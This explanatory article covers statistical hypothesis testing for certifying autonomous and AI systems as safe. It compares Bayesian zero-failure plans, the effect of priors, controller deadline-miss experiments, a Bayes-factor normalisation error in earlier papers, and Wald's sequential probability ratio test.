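# Sequential and fixed-sample hypothesis tests for deciding whether an AI or autonomous system is safe

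## What is decided when safety is tested by observing runs?

A statistical safety test is a way to judge from a limited number of runs whether a system fails rarely enough to go into service. The system may be an engine's fuel controller, a driverless car, a robot arm or a language model. A tester runs it many times, records after each run whether anything unsafe happened, and then passes or rejects the system.

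Testers observe runs because they usually cannot prove that a system is safe. Model checking, the branch of computer science that verifies systems against formal requirements, has numerical methods that calculate the probability of a violation from a model of the system. According to *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013), these methods can handle roughly 10 to 100 million states, which real control systems easily exceed. Observing runs requires little more than a system that one can execute, as Legay and Delahaye (2010) note in *Statistical Model Checking*, but the tester gives up certainty. Younes and Simmons, who pioneered the approach, could only bound the probability of a wrong answer in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* (2006).

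Many safety tests aim instead to find failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this search from estimating how probable failures are. A search that steers a simulated car into a crash shows that the crash can happen, but not whether it would happen once in a hundred ordinary drives or once in a billion.

### Runs, failures and one unknown number

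A run is one complete trial of the system, from its starting conditions to an end point the tester has set. A safety property is a rule that anyone can apply to the record of a run to classify it as safe or a failure, for example "The car keeps at least a metre away from every pedestrian during a two-minute drive." The rule needs a time limit because no finite recording can confirm that a car never hits anyone. Zuliani and colleagues therefore write their properties in a logic where every "always" and "eventually" carries a time limit. They prove that adding up the nested time limits gives a duration after which nothing in the run can change the result, so the simulation can stop there.

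Someone has to choose the rule for what counts as a failure, and that choice affects the result. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example that counts near-misses as failures and finds 17 failures in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. Counting only collisions would presumably give a lower rate for the same runs. With a language model, a run is typically one prompt and its response, and the response can be misclassified. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of a second language model as the judge. By its formula, if a model's true failure rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of real failures but also flags 2% of harmless responses will report failures in about 2.9% of runs.

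Once each run is scored 0 or 1, and if the runs are drawn independently from the same mix of situations, the system's safety under that rule depends only on the failure probability p, the unknown chance that a randomly drawn run is a failure. The success probability is 1 − p. The tester compares p with a safety limit, the largest acceptable failure probability. One failed run does not necessarily show that p is above the limit. If the limit is 1%, a system with p well below it may still fail on its third run. Zuliani and colleagues remark that this makes the problem harder than ordinary model checking, in which one counterexample refutes the claim.

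The limit comes from outside the statistical test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example for automatic emergency braking from the automotive standard ISO 21448. The system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions, so the limit comes from accident statistics and is expressed per distance driven rather than per run.

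The value of p depends on the test as well as the system. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. If the test prompts or test roads do not resemble those of real use, even a flawless inference about p in the tests does not establish p in real use. Legay and Delahaye warn that there is no single p when the system leaves some choices open without attaching probabilities to them.

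### Two hypotheses and two ways to be wrong

A hypothesis test sets a null hypothesis, which stands unless strong evidence overturns it, against an alternative. For a safety test the natural null is that the system is unsafe:

- H₀ (null): p ≥ safety limit
- H₁ (alternative): p < safety limit

If the null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, a tester who has seen no runs, or too few, has no grounds to pass it. Feng and colleagues set up their certification of language models this way, and Betschinske and colleagues do the same for vehicles. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which is about comparing robot policies, calls the null hypothesis "skeptical" and the alternative "desired".

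The tester can make two kinds of error. The false-pass risk, α, is the chance, before testing, that a system at or above the safety limit passes. The false-fail risk, β, is the chance that the test rejects a system good enough to deserve a pass. For language models, Feng and colleagues write that the first error could put unsafe models into use, and that the second keeps safe and useful models out of use. Factory inspectors face the same two risks when they accept or refuse a batch of components, and call them consumer's risk and producer's risk.

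If the null hypothesis is "unsafe", a false pass is a Type I error and a false fail is a Type II error. Much of the model-checking literature reverses these labels because its null is that the system satisfies the property. Legay and Delahaye use that convention, as do Zuliani and colleagues. In *Statistical Model Checking based Analysis of Biological Networks* (2018), a Type I error is therefore "verifying a true property as false", which is a false fail. The convention isn't universal in model checking, since the null in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) is that the property holds with negligible probability. Kaur uses a similar convention outside model checking, taking acceptable risk as H₀ for AI models.

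Mixing up the conventions is an easy way to get a wrong test from correct software. Suppose a tester wants a false-pass risk of 1%, accepts a false-fail risk of 10%, and enters α = 0.01 and β = 0.10 into a tool that uses the reversed convention. The resulting test may pass bad systems up to 10% of the time. If the tester avoids this mistake and states both risks, the naming is harmless. Legay and Delahaye support this with a theorem that one can test the negation of a property by swapping α and β.

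### Why there has to be a gap between good and bad

No test with a fixed number of runs, however large, can pass systems that fail in less than 1% of runs and reject all others while holding the risk of each error to 5%. This is because the chance of passing changes smoothly with the failure rate p. If a system that fails in exactly 1% of runs passes at most 5% of the time, then a system that fails in 0.9999% of runs can pass only slightly more than 5% of the time. The test therefore wrongly rejects this second system, which is below the limit, about 95% of the time.

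More runs do help with systems a little further from the limit, but slowly. Over 10,000 runs, a system with p = 0.99% will fail about 99 times and one with p = 1.01% about 101 times, while luck alone typically shifts either count by about 10. Over a million runs, the expected counts are 9,900 and 10,100, but luck shifts each by about 100, so the two systems are still easy to confuse. The gap between the counts grows in proportion to the number of runs, but the scatter grows only with its square root, so halving the difference that the test must detect roughly quadruples the runs needed. Hardly anyone would do enough runs to tell 0.99% from 1.01%. Checking the evidence as the runs accumulate does not remove this difficulty. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the classic test of this kind, needs more observations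 as the true probability approaches the threshold.

The usual remedy is an indifference region. The tester names one failure probability that is clearly bad and another that is clearly good, and accepts either verdict for anything in between. As a running example, suppose a tester regards a system as bad if 1% of its runs fail and as good if 0.1% do, and sets both risks at 5%. The test may then have at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure probability is 1% or higher, and at most a 5% chance of rejecting one whose failure probability is 0.1% or lower. In 1,000 runs the bad system fails about ten times and the good one about once, and this tenfold difference is much easier to detect.

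The test's error guarantees do not cover a system with p = 0.4%. This is below the 1% safety limit, so a pass would be correct, but the tester has agreed to accept a rejection. A pass is therefore evidence that p is below 1%, but gives little evidence about whether p is as low as 0.1%.

The region in this example was chosen to lie wholly on the safe side of the limit. Legay and Delahaye describe the common practice of centring it on the limit instead, and the model-checking tool PRISM takes a half-width δ as a setting. With a limit of 1% and a δ of half a percentage point, the false-pass guarantee applies only to failure probabilities of 1.5% or more. A system that fails in 1.4% of runs is over the limit, but the guarantee does not cover how often it passes. To reproduce the running example, a user would have to centre the region on a failure probability of 0.55%, with a half-width of 0.45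 percentage points.

### What a guarantee is about, and when testing stops

The risks α and β are frequentist quantities that describe how often the procedure errs. The value of p is fixed but unknown, and only the observed runs are random. An α of 5% means that about one in twenty systems at the limit would pass the test, not that one in twenty of the systems that passed is bad. Suppose 1,000 systems are tested, 900 of them exactly at the 1% limit and 100 at 0.1%, and both risks are exactly 5%. About 45 bad systems and 95 good ones pass, so almost a third of the systems that pass are bad, even though the test's error rates are exactly as specified.

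A Bayesian guarantee concerns the system at hand: given these data, how probable is it that p is below the limit? To get an answer the tester must first spread probability over the possible values of p. This distribution is the prior. Bayes' theorem turns it into the posterior, the distribution after the runs, by weighting each value of p by how well it predicts what happened. For k failures in n runs,

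posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, contains a conclusion of this form: after a certain number of miles and fatalities, there is "only a 5% chance" that the true fatality rate is worse than a stated bound. Most people who commission a test probably want a conclusion like this, but it depends on the prior. Among the 1,000 candidates above, 90% were bad, and a system that passes still has a 32% chance of being bad. If half the candidates had been bad, the same test result would leave a 5% chance.

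In a fixed-sample test, the tester computes the number of runs before starting and decides after the last one. The simplest version is the zero-failure test, which passes the system only if none of the planned runs fails. In a sequential test, the tester checks the evidence as runs arrive and stops by a rule set beforehand, so the number of runs depends on the results. Legay and Delahaye motivate sequential testing by noting that under a fixed plan, the tester keeps simulating even if the early runs already contain enough successes for a pass. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), which uses a fixed-sample bound, lists being able to determine the sample size before the experiments as an advantage.

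A fixed-sample or sequential test can give either a frequentist or a Bayesian guarantee, so there are four kinds of test.

| | Fixed-sample | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequentist** | Do the planned runs, then pass the system if few enough failed. The plan keeps α and β within bounds. | Check as runs arrive and stop when a measure of evidence crosses a limit. The limits keep the error risks within bounds. |
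| **Bayesian** | Do the planned runs, then pass the system if the posterior puts enough probability below the safety limit. | Update the posterior as runs arrive and stop once it favours one hypothesis strongly enough. |

All four are in use. The vehicle test of Betschinske and colleagues is frequentist and uses a fixed amount of driving. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a frequentist test of robot policies that repeats its check with each new batch of data and still bounds the probability of promoting an unsafe policy.

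Many Bayesian tests use the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, with each hypothesis averaged over its own prior. *Bayesian Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (2025) covers planning for a fixed sample, and *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) covers studies that may stop early. Bayes factor tests had classically used a fixed number of samples, but the algorithm by Zuliani and colleagues keeps drawing runs until the factor passes a threshold in favor of either hypothesis.

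Comparing a fixed-sample Bayesian test with the SPRT, which is frequentist and sequential, changes two things at once. If one test needs fewer runs, the reason may be early stopping or a favourable prior. The run counts may also not be comparable, because the two tests provide different guarantees.

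## How does a fixed-sample Bayesian test decide, and how many runs does it need?

In a Bayesian zero-failure test, the number of planned runs, K, must be large enough that if none of them fails, the posterior probability that the system is bad is low. Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues derive K for controllers in cars and circuits in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, but the derivation works for any system whose runs are independent and are each classed as either safe or a failure.

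Let s stand for the success probability, 1 − p, and let c be the lowest success probability the tester will accept. A safety limit of 1% means c = 0.99, and a system is bad if s is below c. Suppose the tester begins with a uniform prior, which treats every value of s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A system with success probability s gets through K runs without a failure with probability sᴷ. By Bayes' theorem the posterior density after K safe runs is therefore proportional to sᴷ. The posterior probability that the system is bad is the share of the area under that curve that lies below c:

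P(s < c | K safe runs) = ∫₀ᶜ sᴷ ds ÷ ∫₀¹ sᴷ ds = cᴷ⁺¹.

The tester wants this to be at most some small α, which requires

K + 1 ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ ln(1/c).

For c = 0.99 and α = 5% the right-hand side is 298.07. K + 1 must then be 299, so 298 safe runs are enough. (Ghosh and colleagues leave out the "+ 1" when they solve for K, which costs one unnecessary run.)

The classical zero-failure test needs 299 runs, because a system exactly at the limit gets through K runs with probability cᴷ, and 0.99ᴷ first drops below 5% at K = 299. The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as one extra safe run. α is the false-pass risk in the classical test and a posterior probability in the Bayesian one. With a uniform prior the two are almost equal, since a system at the limit passes the 298-run Bayesian test 5.004% of the time. With other priors they can differ greatly.

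At c = 0.99, each tenfold cut in α adds about 229 runs, so α = 1% takes 458 runs and α = 0.1% takes 687. Tightening the safety limit adds far more runs, because K grows almost in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − c). With α at 5%, a limit of 0.1% takes 2,994 safe runs and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,955. K depends only on α and c, so the length of a run and the number of ways it can unfold affect how much work each run takes, but not how many runs the tester needs.

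### Room for a few failures

A zero-failure test often rejects good systems. In the running example, the good system fails in 0.1% of its runs, so it has only a 74% chance of completing 298 runs without a failure. The test rejects it about one time in four, far more often than the 5% the example allows. The tester can lower this risk by planning more runs and allowing one or two failures.

With a uniform prior and k failures in n runs, the posterior density is proportional to sⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − s)ᵏ. The area below c has a convenient form: it equals the probability that a system exactly at the limit would have k or fewer failures in n + 1 runs. The classical plan uses the same probability for n runs. The Bayesian plan therefore always needs exactly one run fewer, however many failures it allows. For a 1% limit and α = 5%, the plans are:

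| Failures allowed | Runs, Bayesian (uniform prior) | Runs, classical | Chance that the Bayesian plan rejects a system with p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | 299 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 472 | 473 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 627 | 628 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 772 | 773 | 0.8% |

The running example caps both risks at 5%, so a fixed-sample test needs about 628 runs with two failures allowed, roughly twice as many as the zero-failure test. The Bayesian plan with 627 runs lets a system at the limit pass 5.02% of the time, slightly above the cap. The tester has to choose how many failures to allow before the first run. If they plan 298 runs and extend the test to 472 after seeing a failure, they are running a different test with different risks.

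Clinical statisticians plan trials in a similar way. In *BESS*, Bi and Ji (2026) ask the investigator to suppose a result, such as a given difference in response rates, and then find the smallest sample at which that result would make the posterior probability of success high enough. In the classical calculation, the investigator instead assumes a true value for the drug's effect and chooses a sample size that controls how often the trial would err. Bi and Ji argue that their version is easier to interpret because it concerns the decision in the current trial. In the zero-failure test, the supposed result is that no run fails.

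### What the prior does to the number of runs

The uniform prior puts 99% of its probability on success probabilities below 0.99, so the tester starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the system reaching 0.99, even though the prior may look neutral. A different prior changes K, sometimes by a lot.

The usual alternatives are Beta distributions, whose density is proportional to sᵃ⁻¹(1 − s)ᵇ⁻¹. The uniform prior has a = b = 1. Each safe run adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution. Using a Beta prior is like starting with the uniform prior and seeing a − 1 safe runs and b − 1 failures before the test begins. These imaginary failures matter most, because in a test for rare failures, one failure outweighs many safe runs.

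The Jeffreys prior, a standard default when little is known, has a = b = ½, which amounts to half a failure fewer than the uniform prior. It concentrates probability near s = 0 and s = 1, and puts 6.4% on success probabilities above 0.99 instead of 1%. The posterior probability that the system is bad falls below 5% after 191 safe runs, more than a third fewer than the uniform prior requires. But a system exactly at the 1% limit passes 191 runs without a failure 14.7% of the time. The Bayesian guarantee still holds for anyone who accepts the prior, but this false-pass risk is almost three times the limit for a regulator who wants at most one in twenty borderline systems to pass.

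In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues compare the uniform prior with two Beta priors at c = 0.99. One peaks at s = 0.25 and represents a cautious tester who expects a poor system. It requires roughly twice as many safe runs as the uniform prior. The other peaks at s = 0.99 and represents a tester who is fairly sure that s is close to 0.99 but does not know on which side. It also requires more runs than the uniform prior, except when K is small, where it has a slight advantage. They explain that this prior puts a lot of probability just below 0.99, and it takes many runs to tell such a system from one just above. The plotted quantity is the posterior probability that the system is bad, although they label it a type I error.

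One can reproduce both effects with simple numbers. Beta(2, 4) peaks at 0.25 and Beta(100, 2) peaks at 0.99. These are illustrative choices, with α again at 5%:

| Prior on s | Prior probability that the system is bad | Safe runs needed | Chance that a system at the 1% limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 93.6% | 191 | 14.7% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 99% | 298 | 5.0% |
| Beta(100, 2) | 73% | 372 | 2.4% |
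| Beta(2, 4) | over 99.99% | 768 | 0.04% |

A tester who uses the Beta(100, 2) prior starts out much more confident in the system than one who uses the uniform prior, but needs 74 more runs. This is because the prior includes one imaginary failure, which its 99 imaginary safe runs do not offset. The prior probability that the system is bad is therefore a poor guide to K. K depends on how much prior probability lies just below the limit compared with how much lies well above it.

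A prior can also include data from an earlier trial. Bi and Ji describe one that starts close to the Jeffreys prior and adds the earlier trial's successes and failures. If the prior includes 100 safe runs of a previous software version, a tester would need only 91 new ones. This saving is legitimate if the new version has the same failure probability as the old one, but the test may be meant to find out whether it does.

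### Controllers that miss their deadlines

The most detailed use of the zero-failure test on autonomous systems is in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing of Controller Implementations Under Timing Uncertainties* (Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) and the same group's journal article, which contains the derivation above.

Both papers study feedback controllers, programs that read the state of a machine at regular intervals and compute a correction, such as a steering angle. Each correction has a deadline, and when many programs share a processor, some corrections miss it. The machine then drifts from the path it would have followed with perfect timing. The papers consider four policies for handling a missed deadline, which combine two choices. The machine can either repeat the last correction ("Hold") or apply none ("Zero"), and the late computation can either end at once ("Kill") or finish while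 the next one is skipped ("Skip-Next").

Each run is a random sequence of met and missed deadlines over 150 time steps, drawn with equal probability from all sequences that satisfy a rule such as "at most three misses in a row". A run's deviation is the greatest distance at any time step between the resulting path and the ideal one. Checking every sequence is infeasible, because without the rule there would be 2¹⁵⁰ of them, about 10⁴⁵.

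Control engineers more often ask whether a system is stable, meaning it eventually settles down, but a stable car can swerve out of its lane before it does. Slides for the 2022 paper by Ghosh and colleagues show simulated paths of a small model car, the F1Tenth. All are stable, but some leave the safe zone. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, a later overview from the group by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, gives the same reason for measuring deviation and applies the statistical approach to designing schedules that keep a system safe.

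The aim is to find a distance that at least 99% of random runs stay within. So the authors don't test one fixed safety rule. They search for a bound that can pass the test, in a loop:

1. **Guess.** Draw 50 random runs and take the largest deviation plus a small margin of 0.001.
2. **Verify.** Draw up to K new runs. If all of them stay within the bound, accept it and stop.
3. **Refine.** If a run exceeds the bound, stop the round, set the bound to that run's deviation plus the margin, and go back to step 2.

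In a worked example with five time steps, two random sequences give a first guess of 0.1462 for the bound. A run in the first round exceeds it, so the bound rises to 0.2262, which the second round accepts. The loop repeats the test until it accepts a bound, which raises a separate question about the error guarantee.

With c = 0.99 and α = 2.39 × 10⁻⁶, a round takes 1,287 safe runs (the published formula gives 1,288), over four times as many as α = 5% would require. False fails loosen the final bound, although both papers treat them as irrelevant because the loop ends only when it accepts a bound. A bound that 99.9% of runs respect easily meets c = 0.99, yet a round rejects it 72% of the time. To have an even chance of being accepted in a round, a bound must be so wide that only about one run in 1,860 exceeds it.

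The paper compares its loop with reachability analysis, which computes regions guaranteed to contain every possible path. The version used for comparison takes a few time steps at once, follows all possible paths through them, draws a box around the results and continues from the box. The boxes make this method pessimistic, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps per stage.

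There are four benchmarks: an electrical circuit of resistors and capacitors (the RC network), an electric steering system, an unstable system with two state variables, and the F1Tenth car. Each may miss up to three deadlines in a row, except the unstable system, which may miss only one. The journal version starts each system from a square of possible states rather than a single point, so each run traces a moving region. The run's deviation is the Hausdorff distance between regions, which is the farthest that any point of one lies from the nearest point of the other. A round of more than 1,000 runs requires over 150,000 distance calculations. Ghosh and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 50 times per case. In the table, the figure before each slash is the average for the statistical method, and the figure after it is the result for reachability analysis.

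| | Hold, Kill | Zero, Kill | Hold, Skip-Next | Zero, Skip-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RC network**, bound | 2.277 / 2.277 | 2.277 / 2.277 | 2.277 / 2.277 | 2.277 / 2.277 |
| seconds | 1.7 / 0.9 | 1.8 / 1.0 | 1.9 / 0.9 | 1.8 / 1.0 |
| **Electric steering**, bound | 4.568 / 4.795 | 9.297 / 10.226 | 4.573 / 8.882 | 9.168 / 10.625 |
| seconds | 1.7 / 1.6 | 2.9 / 47 | 1.8 / 178 | 2.9 / 183 |
| **Unstable system**, bound | 3.959 / 4.269 | 14.969 / none | 4.632 / 5.162 | 12.767 / none |
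| seconds | 1.5 / 1.1 | 2.5 / over 3,600 | 2.0 / 3.8 | 3.0 / over 3,600 |
| **F1Tenth car**, bound | 10.42 / 10.425 | 19.08 / none | 18.53 / none | 18.90 / none |
| seconds | 1.8 / 171 | 2.9 / over 3,600 | 3.1 / over 3,600 | 2.8 / over 3,600 |

The statistical method never took much more than three seconds, while reachability analysis failed to finish within an hour in five of the sixteen cases. The statistical method's tighter bounds are harder to interpret than its speed, because they cover at least 99% of permitted sequences, whereas reachability bounds cover all of them. For electric steering under Hold and Skip-Next, the statistical bound is 4.573 and the reachability bound is 8.882. These experiments can't show whether the boxes were far too pessimistic or some very rare sequences take the steering well beyond 4.573. Where the two bounds nearly agree, as for the RC network, the true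 maximum lies in the narrow range between them.

In the 2022 paper, Ghosh and colleagues started from a single state and reported a larger lead over reachability analysis. For electric steering under Hold and Kill, their bound was 3.809 after 1.7 seconds, against 12.37 after 31 seconds for reachability analysis. Under Hold and Skip-Next, it was 4.65 after 3.3 seconds, against 12.38 after 2,845 seconds. Reachability analysis timed out on the unstable system under all four policies. The two papers cannot be compared entry by entry because they differ in their starting states and in the equations printed for two of the four systems. The 2022 equations for electric steering are the same as those for the RC network, presumably because of a copying mistake.

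One entry in the 2022 results can't be right. For the F1Tenth car under Hold and Kill, the statistical bound is 8.763 and the reachability bound is 6.01. The statistical bound is always the deviation of some simulated run plus 0.001, so at least one run must have strayed about 8.76 from the ideal path. If so, 6.01 was not a bound on all runs, although the paper treats this as a case where reachability analysis happened to be tighter. The journal version has 10.42 and 10.425 for this case, which are consistent.

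The journal version also varies c from 0.9 to 0.9999 with α roughly constant, which takes a round from about 120 runs to about 129,000. The RC network's bound did not change, and the unstable system's bound settled at around c = 0.995. The F1Tenth car's results remained widely scattered between repetitions, although a separate calculation showed that the car is stable with up to three misses in a row. The journal version suggests that the car behaves erratically before it settles. It advises raising c until the bound stops changing much, which is sensible, but if the bound never settles, the system probably has a long tail of rare large deviations, and a 99% guarantee is weakest for such a system.

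Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, use the same test to investigate a system after it has operated. Suppose a jet engine's log has noisy and missing entries, and an investigator wants to know whether the engine was ever in an unsafe state. The method simulates random histories, discards those that contradict the log, and declares the system probably safe if K of the remaining ones are all safe. It needs no formal model, so it also works on a car controlled by a neural network. Because it discards some histories, it needs more than K simulations. As the share of time steps with a log entry rose from 3% to 11%, the share of simulated histories that fitted the log fell from 31% to 2.7%, and the analysis time rose from 17 to 226 seconds. Their settings imply a K of about 1,145, which would take roughly 42,000 simulations if 2.7% of histories fit the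 log.

### The authors' case against a sequential test

Both papers on controllers say that a sequential test would also work in principle. Ghosh and colleagues give four reasons in the journal version for preferring the fixed-sample test:

- The number of runs does not depend on how many paths the system could take, or even on whether that number is finite.
- The test places no restriction on how the paths are distributed. It is enough that the tester can draw runs from that distribution.
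- The tester can compute the exact number of runs beforehand, which is impossible with a sequential test.
- A single counterexample ends the round and supplies the next bound. This makes the final bound more conservative and saves time on bounds that are unlikely to pass, whereas a sequential test may run into several counterexamples in one round.

The 2022 list is almost the same, but Ghosh and colleagues say that sequential tests share the first property. They also put the last point more strongly, saying that a counterexample is a known violation of the safety estimate and that they do not want a test that can accept a bound despite known violations. This is partly why they reject a method based on confidence intervals. Ghosh and André repeat two of the reasons, that the test works with any distribution and that one can compute K in advance.

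### A Bayes factor that is really posterior odds

The two papers on controllers use practically the same number of runs per round, but the errors they attach to it differ by a factor of 100. The journal version gives α = 2.39 × 10⁻⁶. In the 2022 paper, Ghosh and colleagues set a threshold of B = 4.15 × 10⁵ for the Bayes factor and bound the type I error by

c ÷ (c + (1 − c)B),

which comes to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The journal figure is the correct one. The mistake lies in what the 2022 paper calls a Bayes factor.

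Because a Bayes factor averages each hypothesis over its own prior, *Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering* (2016) writes it as a ratio of weighted sums. The weights within each hypothesis must add up to 1. Under a uniform prior, the bad range from 0 to 0.99 has a total weight of 0.99 and the good range has only 0.01, so one must divide by those totals. Bi and Ji do this explicitly, with a normalising constant for each hypothesis. The 2022 paper leaves the division out and computes

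∫꜀¹ sᴷ ds ÷ ∫₀ᶜ sᴷ ds = (1 − cᴷ⁺¹) ÷ cᴷ⁺¹.

This is the posterior probability that the system is good divided by the posterior probability that it is bad, in other words the posterior odds. A quick check is to set K = 0. Without any data a Bayes factor must be 1, since nothing has favoured either hypothesis. The formula gives 1/99, which is the prior odds. The true Bayes factor is 99 times larger:

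Bayes factor = (c ÷ (1 − c)) × (1 − cᴷ⁺¹) ÷ cᴷ⁺¹.

The error formula multiplies the Bayes factor by the prior odds, here 1 to 99, and converts the result into a probability. This works for a true Bayes factor, but the 2022 ratio already includes the prior odds, so the calculation counts the prior against the system twice.

The problem goes back to Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2017), in *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They wanted to find ranges of inputs around a known failure in which at least 99% of inputs also cause a failure, for example in a simulated artificial pancreas. They correctly note that a uniform prior gives the two hypotheses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but then apply the error formula to the unnormalised ratio, which counts the prior twice. They write that a Bayes factor of 100 counts as "decisive" in the literature,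 but that by their formula it would leave a chance of almost one half of drawing the wrong conclusion. So they aimed for a Bayes factor of about 10⁵ and settled on 1,300 runs. Their ratio exceeds 100 after 459 unanimous runs, when the posterior probability of being wrong is about 1%.

The following table recomputes the figures for c = 0.99 and three thresholds. The middle threshold is Ghosh and André's default, and they use the same ratio and error formula.

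| Threshold B | Runs until the published ratio exceeds B | Error by the published formula | Actual posterior probability that the hypothesis is false | Runs until a true Bayes factor exceeds B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 459 | 49.7% | 0.98% | 69 |
| 10⁵ | 1,145 | 0.099% | 0.0010% | 688 |
| 4.15 × 10⁵ | 1,287 | 0.024% | 0.00024% | 829 |

Diwakaran and colleagues use 1,300 runs with B = 4.15 × 10⁵, but 1,300 runs give a ratio of 4.77 × 10⁵. The lower ratio corresponds to about 1,287 runs, the number that the papers on controllers effectively adopted.

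The mistake made the tests about 100 times stricter than the 2022 paper stated, so it did not lead anyone to accept a bound on too little evidence. It did lead to extra computing and looser bounds. A tester who accepted the stated error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ could have stopped each round after 829 runs, 36% fewer than the tests used. In the journal version, Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the posterior probability directly, although they still include a section heading about the advantages of "Jeffreys's Bayes Factor".

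Correcting the formula without thinking about the prior could do more harm than the original mistake. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the data under the null hypothesis divided by its probability under the alternative, so the prior probabilities of the hypotheses must be chosen separately. Bi and Ji mention making them equal, which looks like a natural choice. A true Bayes factor of 19 then gives a 95% posterior probability that the system is good, and at c = 0.99 only 17 safe runs are needed to reach it. A system that fails in exactly 1% of its runs would pass such a test 84% of the time. The calculation is valid, but the prior puts half its probability on success rates above 99% and most of the other half on systems so bad that 17 runs are enough to expose them.

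## How does a sequential test know when to stop?

Suppose a tester has planned 298 runs and the 250th is the first to fail. The zero-failure test rejects the system. But one failure in 250 runs is about as probable for a system that fails 1% of the time as for one that fails 0.1% of the time, so the evidence barely favors either rate and a sequential test would continue.

The classic rule for when to stop is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald (1945) set out as part of a general theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Wald first developed it for testing anti-aircraft gunnery during the Second World War, according to *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (Zhang, Mei and Cummings, 2022).

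### A running score

The SPRT compares two exact failure probabilities, here 0.1% for the good system and 1% for the bad one. After each run the tester computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the system is good, divided by their probability if it is bad. With n safe runs and k failures it is

ratio = (0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ × (0.001 ÷ 0.01)ᵏ.

Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum, so the tester can keep a running score:

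score = 0.00905 × n − 2.303 × k.

Each safe run adds ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) = 0.00905, because safe runs are only slightly more common in the good system. Each failure subtracts ln 10 = 2.303, because failures are ten times as common in the bad one.

Wald's rule is to pass the system when the ratio reaches (1 − β) ÷ α and to reject it when the ratio falls to β ÷ (1 − α). With both risks at 5% these limits are 19 and 1/19, or +2.944 and −2.944 on the score. A system that never fails therefore passes after 326 runs. One failure takes about 254 further safe runs to make up for. The whole test fits in a small table:

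| Failures so far | Passes at run | Rejected if the latest failure came no later than run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | never |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |
| 4 | 1,348 | 696 |

A single failure never leads to rejection, even on the first run, because it moves the total only 2.303 toward a limit that starts 2.944 away. Younes (2005), in *Verification and Planning for Stochastic Processes with Asynchronous Events*, plots the number of outcomes of one kind against the number of runs. The two limits become parallel lines, and testing continues while the path stays between them. The lines never meet, so the test has no maximum number of runs, although Wald proved that it ends eventually with probability 1.

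The classical zero-failure plan, stopped at its first failure, is a special case of the sequential test. If the tester defines a good system as one that never fails, a single failure rules out "good" and the ratio drops to zero. Each safe run adds ln(1 ÷ 0.99) to the log of the ratio, so with a pass limit of 1/α = 20, the system passes after 299 safe runs. Younes cites a 1960 proof by Anderson and Friedman that no test with equally low risks needs fewer runs than a plan of this kind, whatever the true failure probability.

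### Why the limits are only approximate

Every series of results that ends in a pass is at least 19 times as probable for the good system as for the bad one. Adding up all such series gives

P(pass, if good) ≥ 19 × P(pass, if bad).

The left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so the bad system passes at most 1/19 of the time, or 5.26%. In general, the actual false-pass risk can be as high as α ÷ (1 − β), and by the same argument the actual false-fail risk can be as high as β ÷ (1 − α). Wald also showed that the two actual risks add up to no more than α + β, so at most one can exceed its target.

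The test would meet its targets exactly if the ratio always landed on a limit, but it usually jumps past, which statisticians call overshoot. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, constructs a case without overshoot, in which every observation either multiplies or divides the ratio by the same number and both limits are powers of that number. Safety data don't fit this case because the score rises by 0.00905 at a time but falls by 2.303. It therefore barely overshoots when a system passes but can overshoot by a lot when one is rejected.

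In the running example, adding up the probabilities of all the ways the test can end gives an actual false-pass risk of 5.1% and a false-fail risk of 2.3%. Younes says that in practice both risks often stay below their targets, but here the false-pass risk, the more dangerous of the two, slightly exceeds its target.

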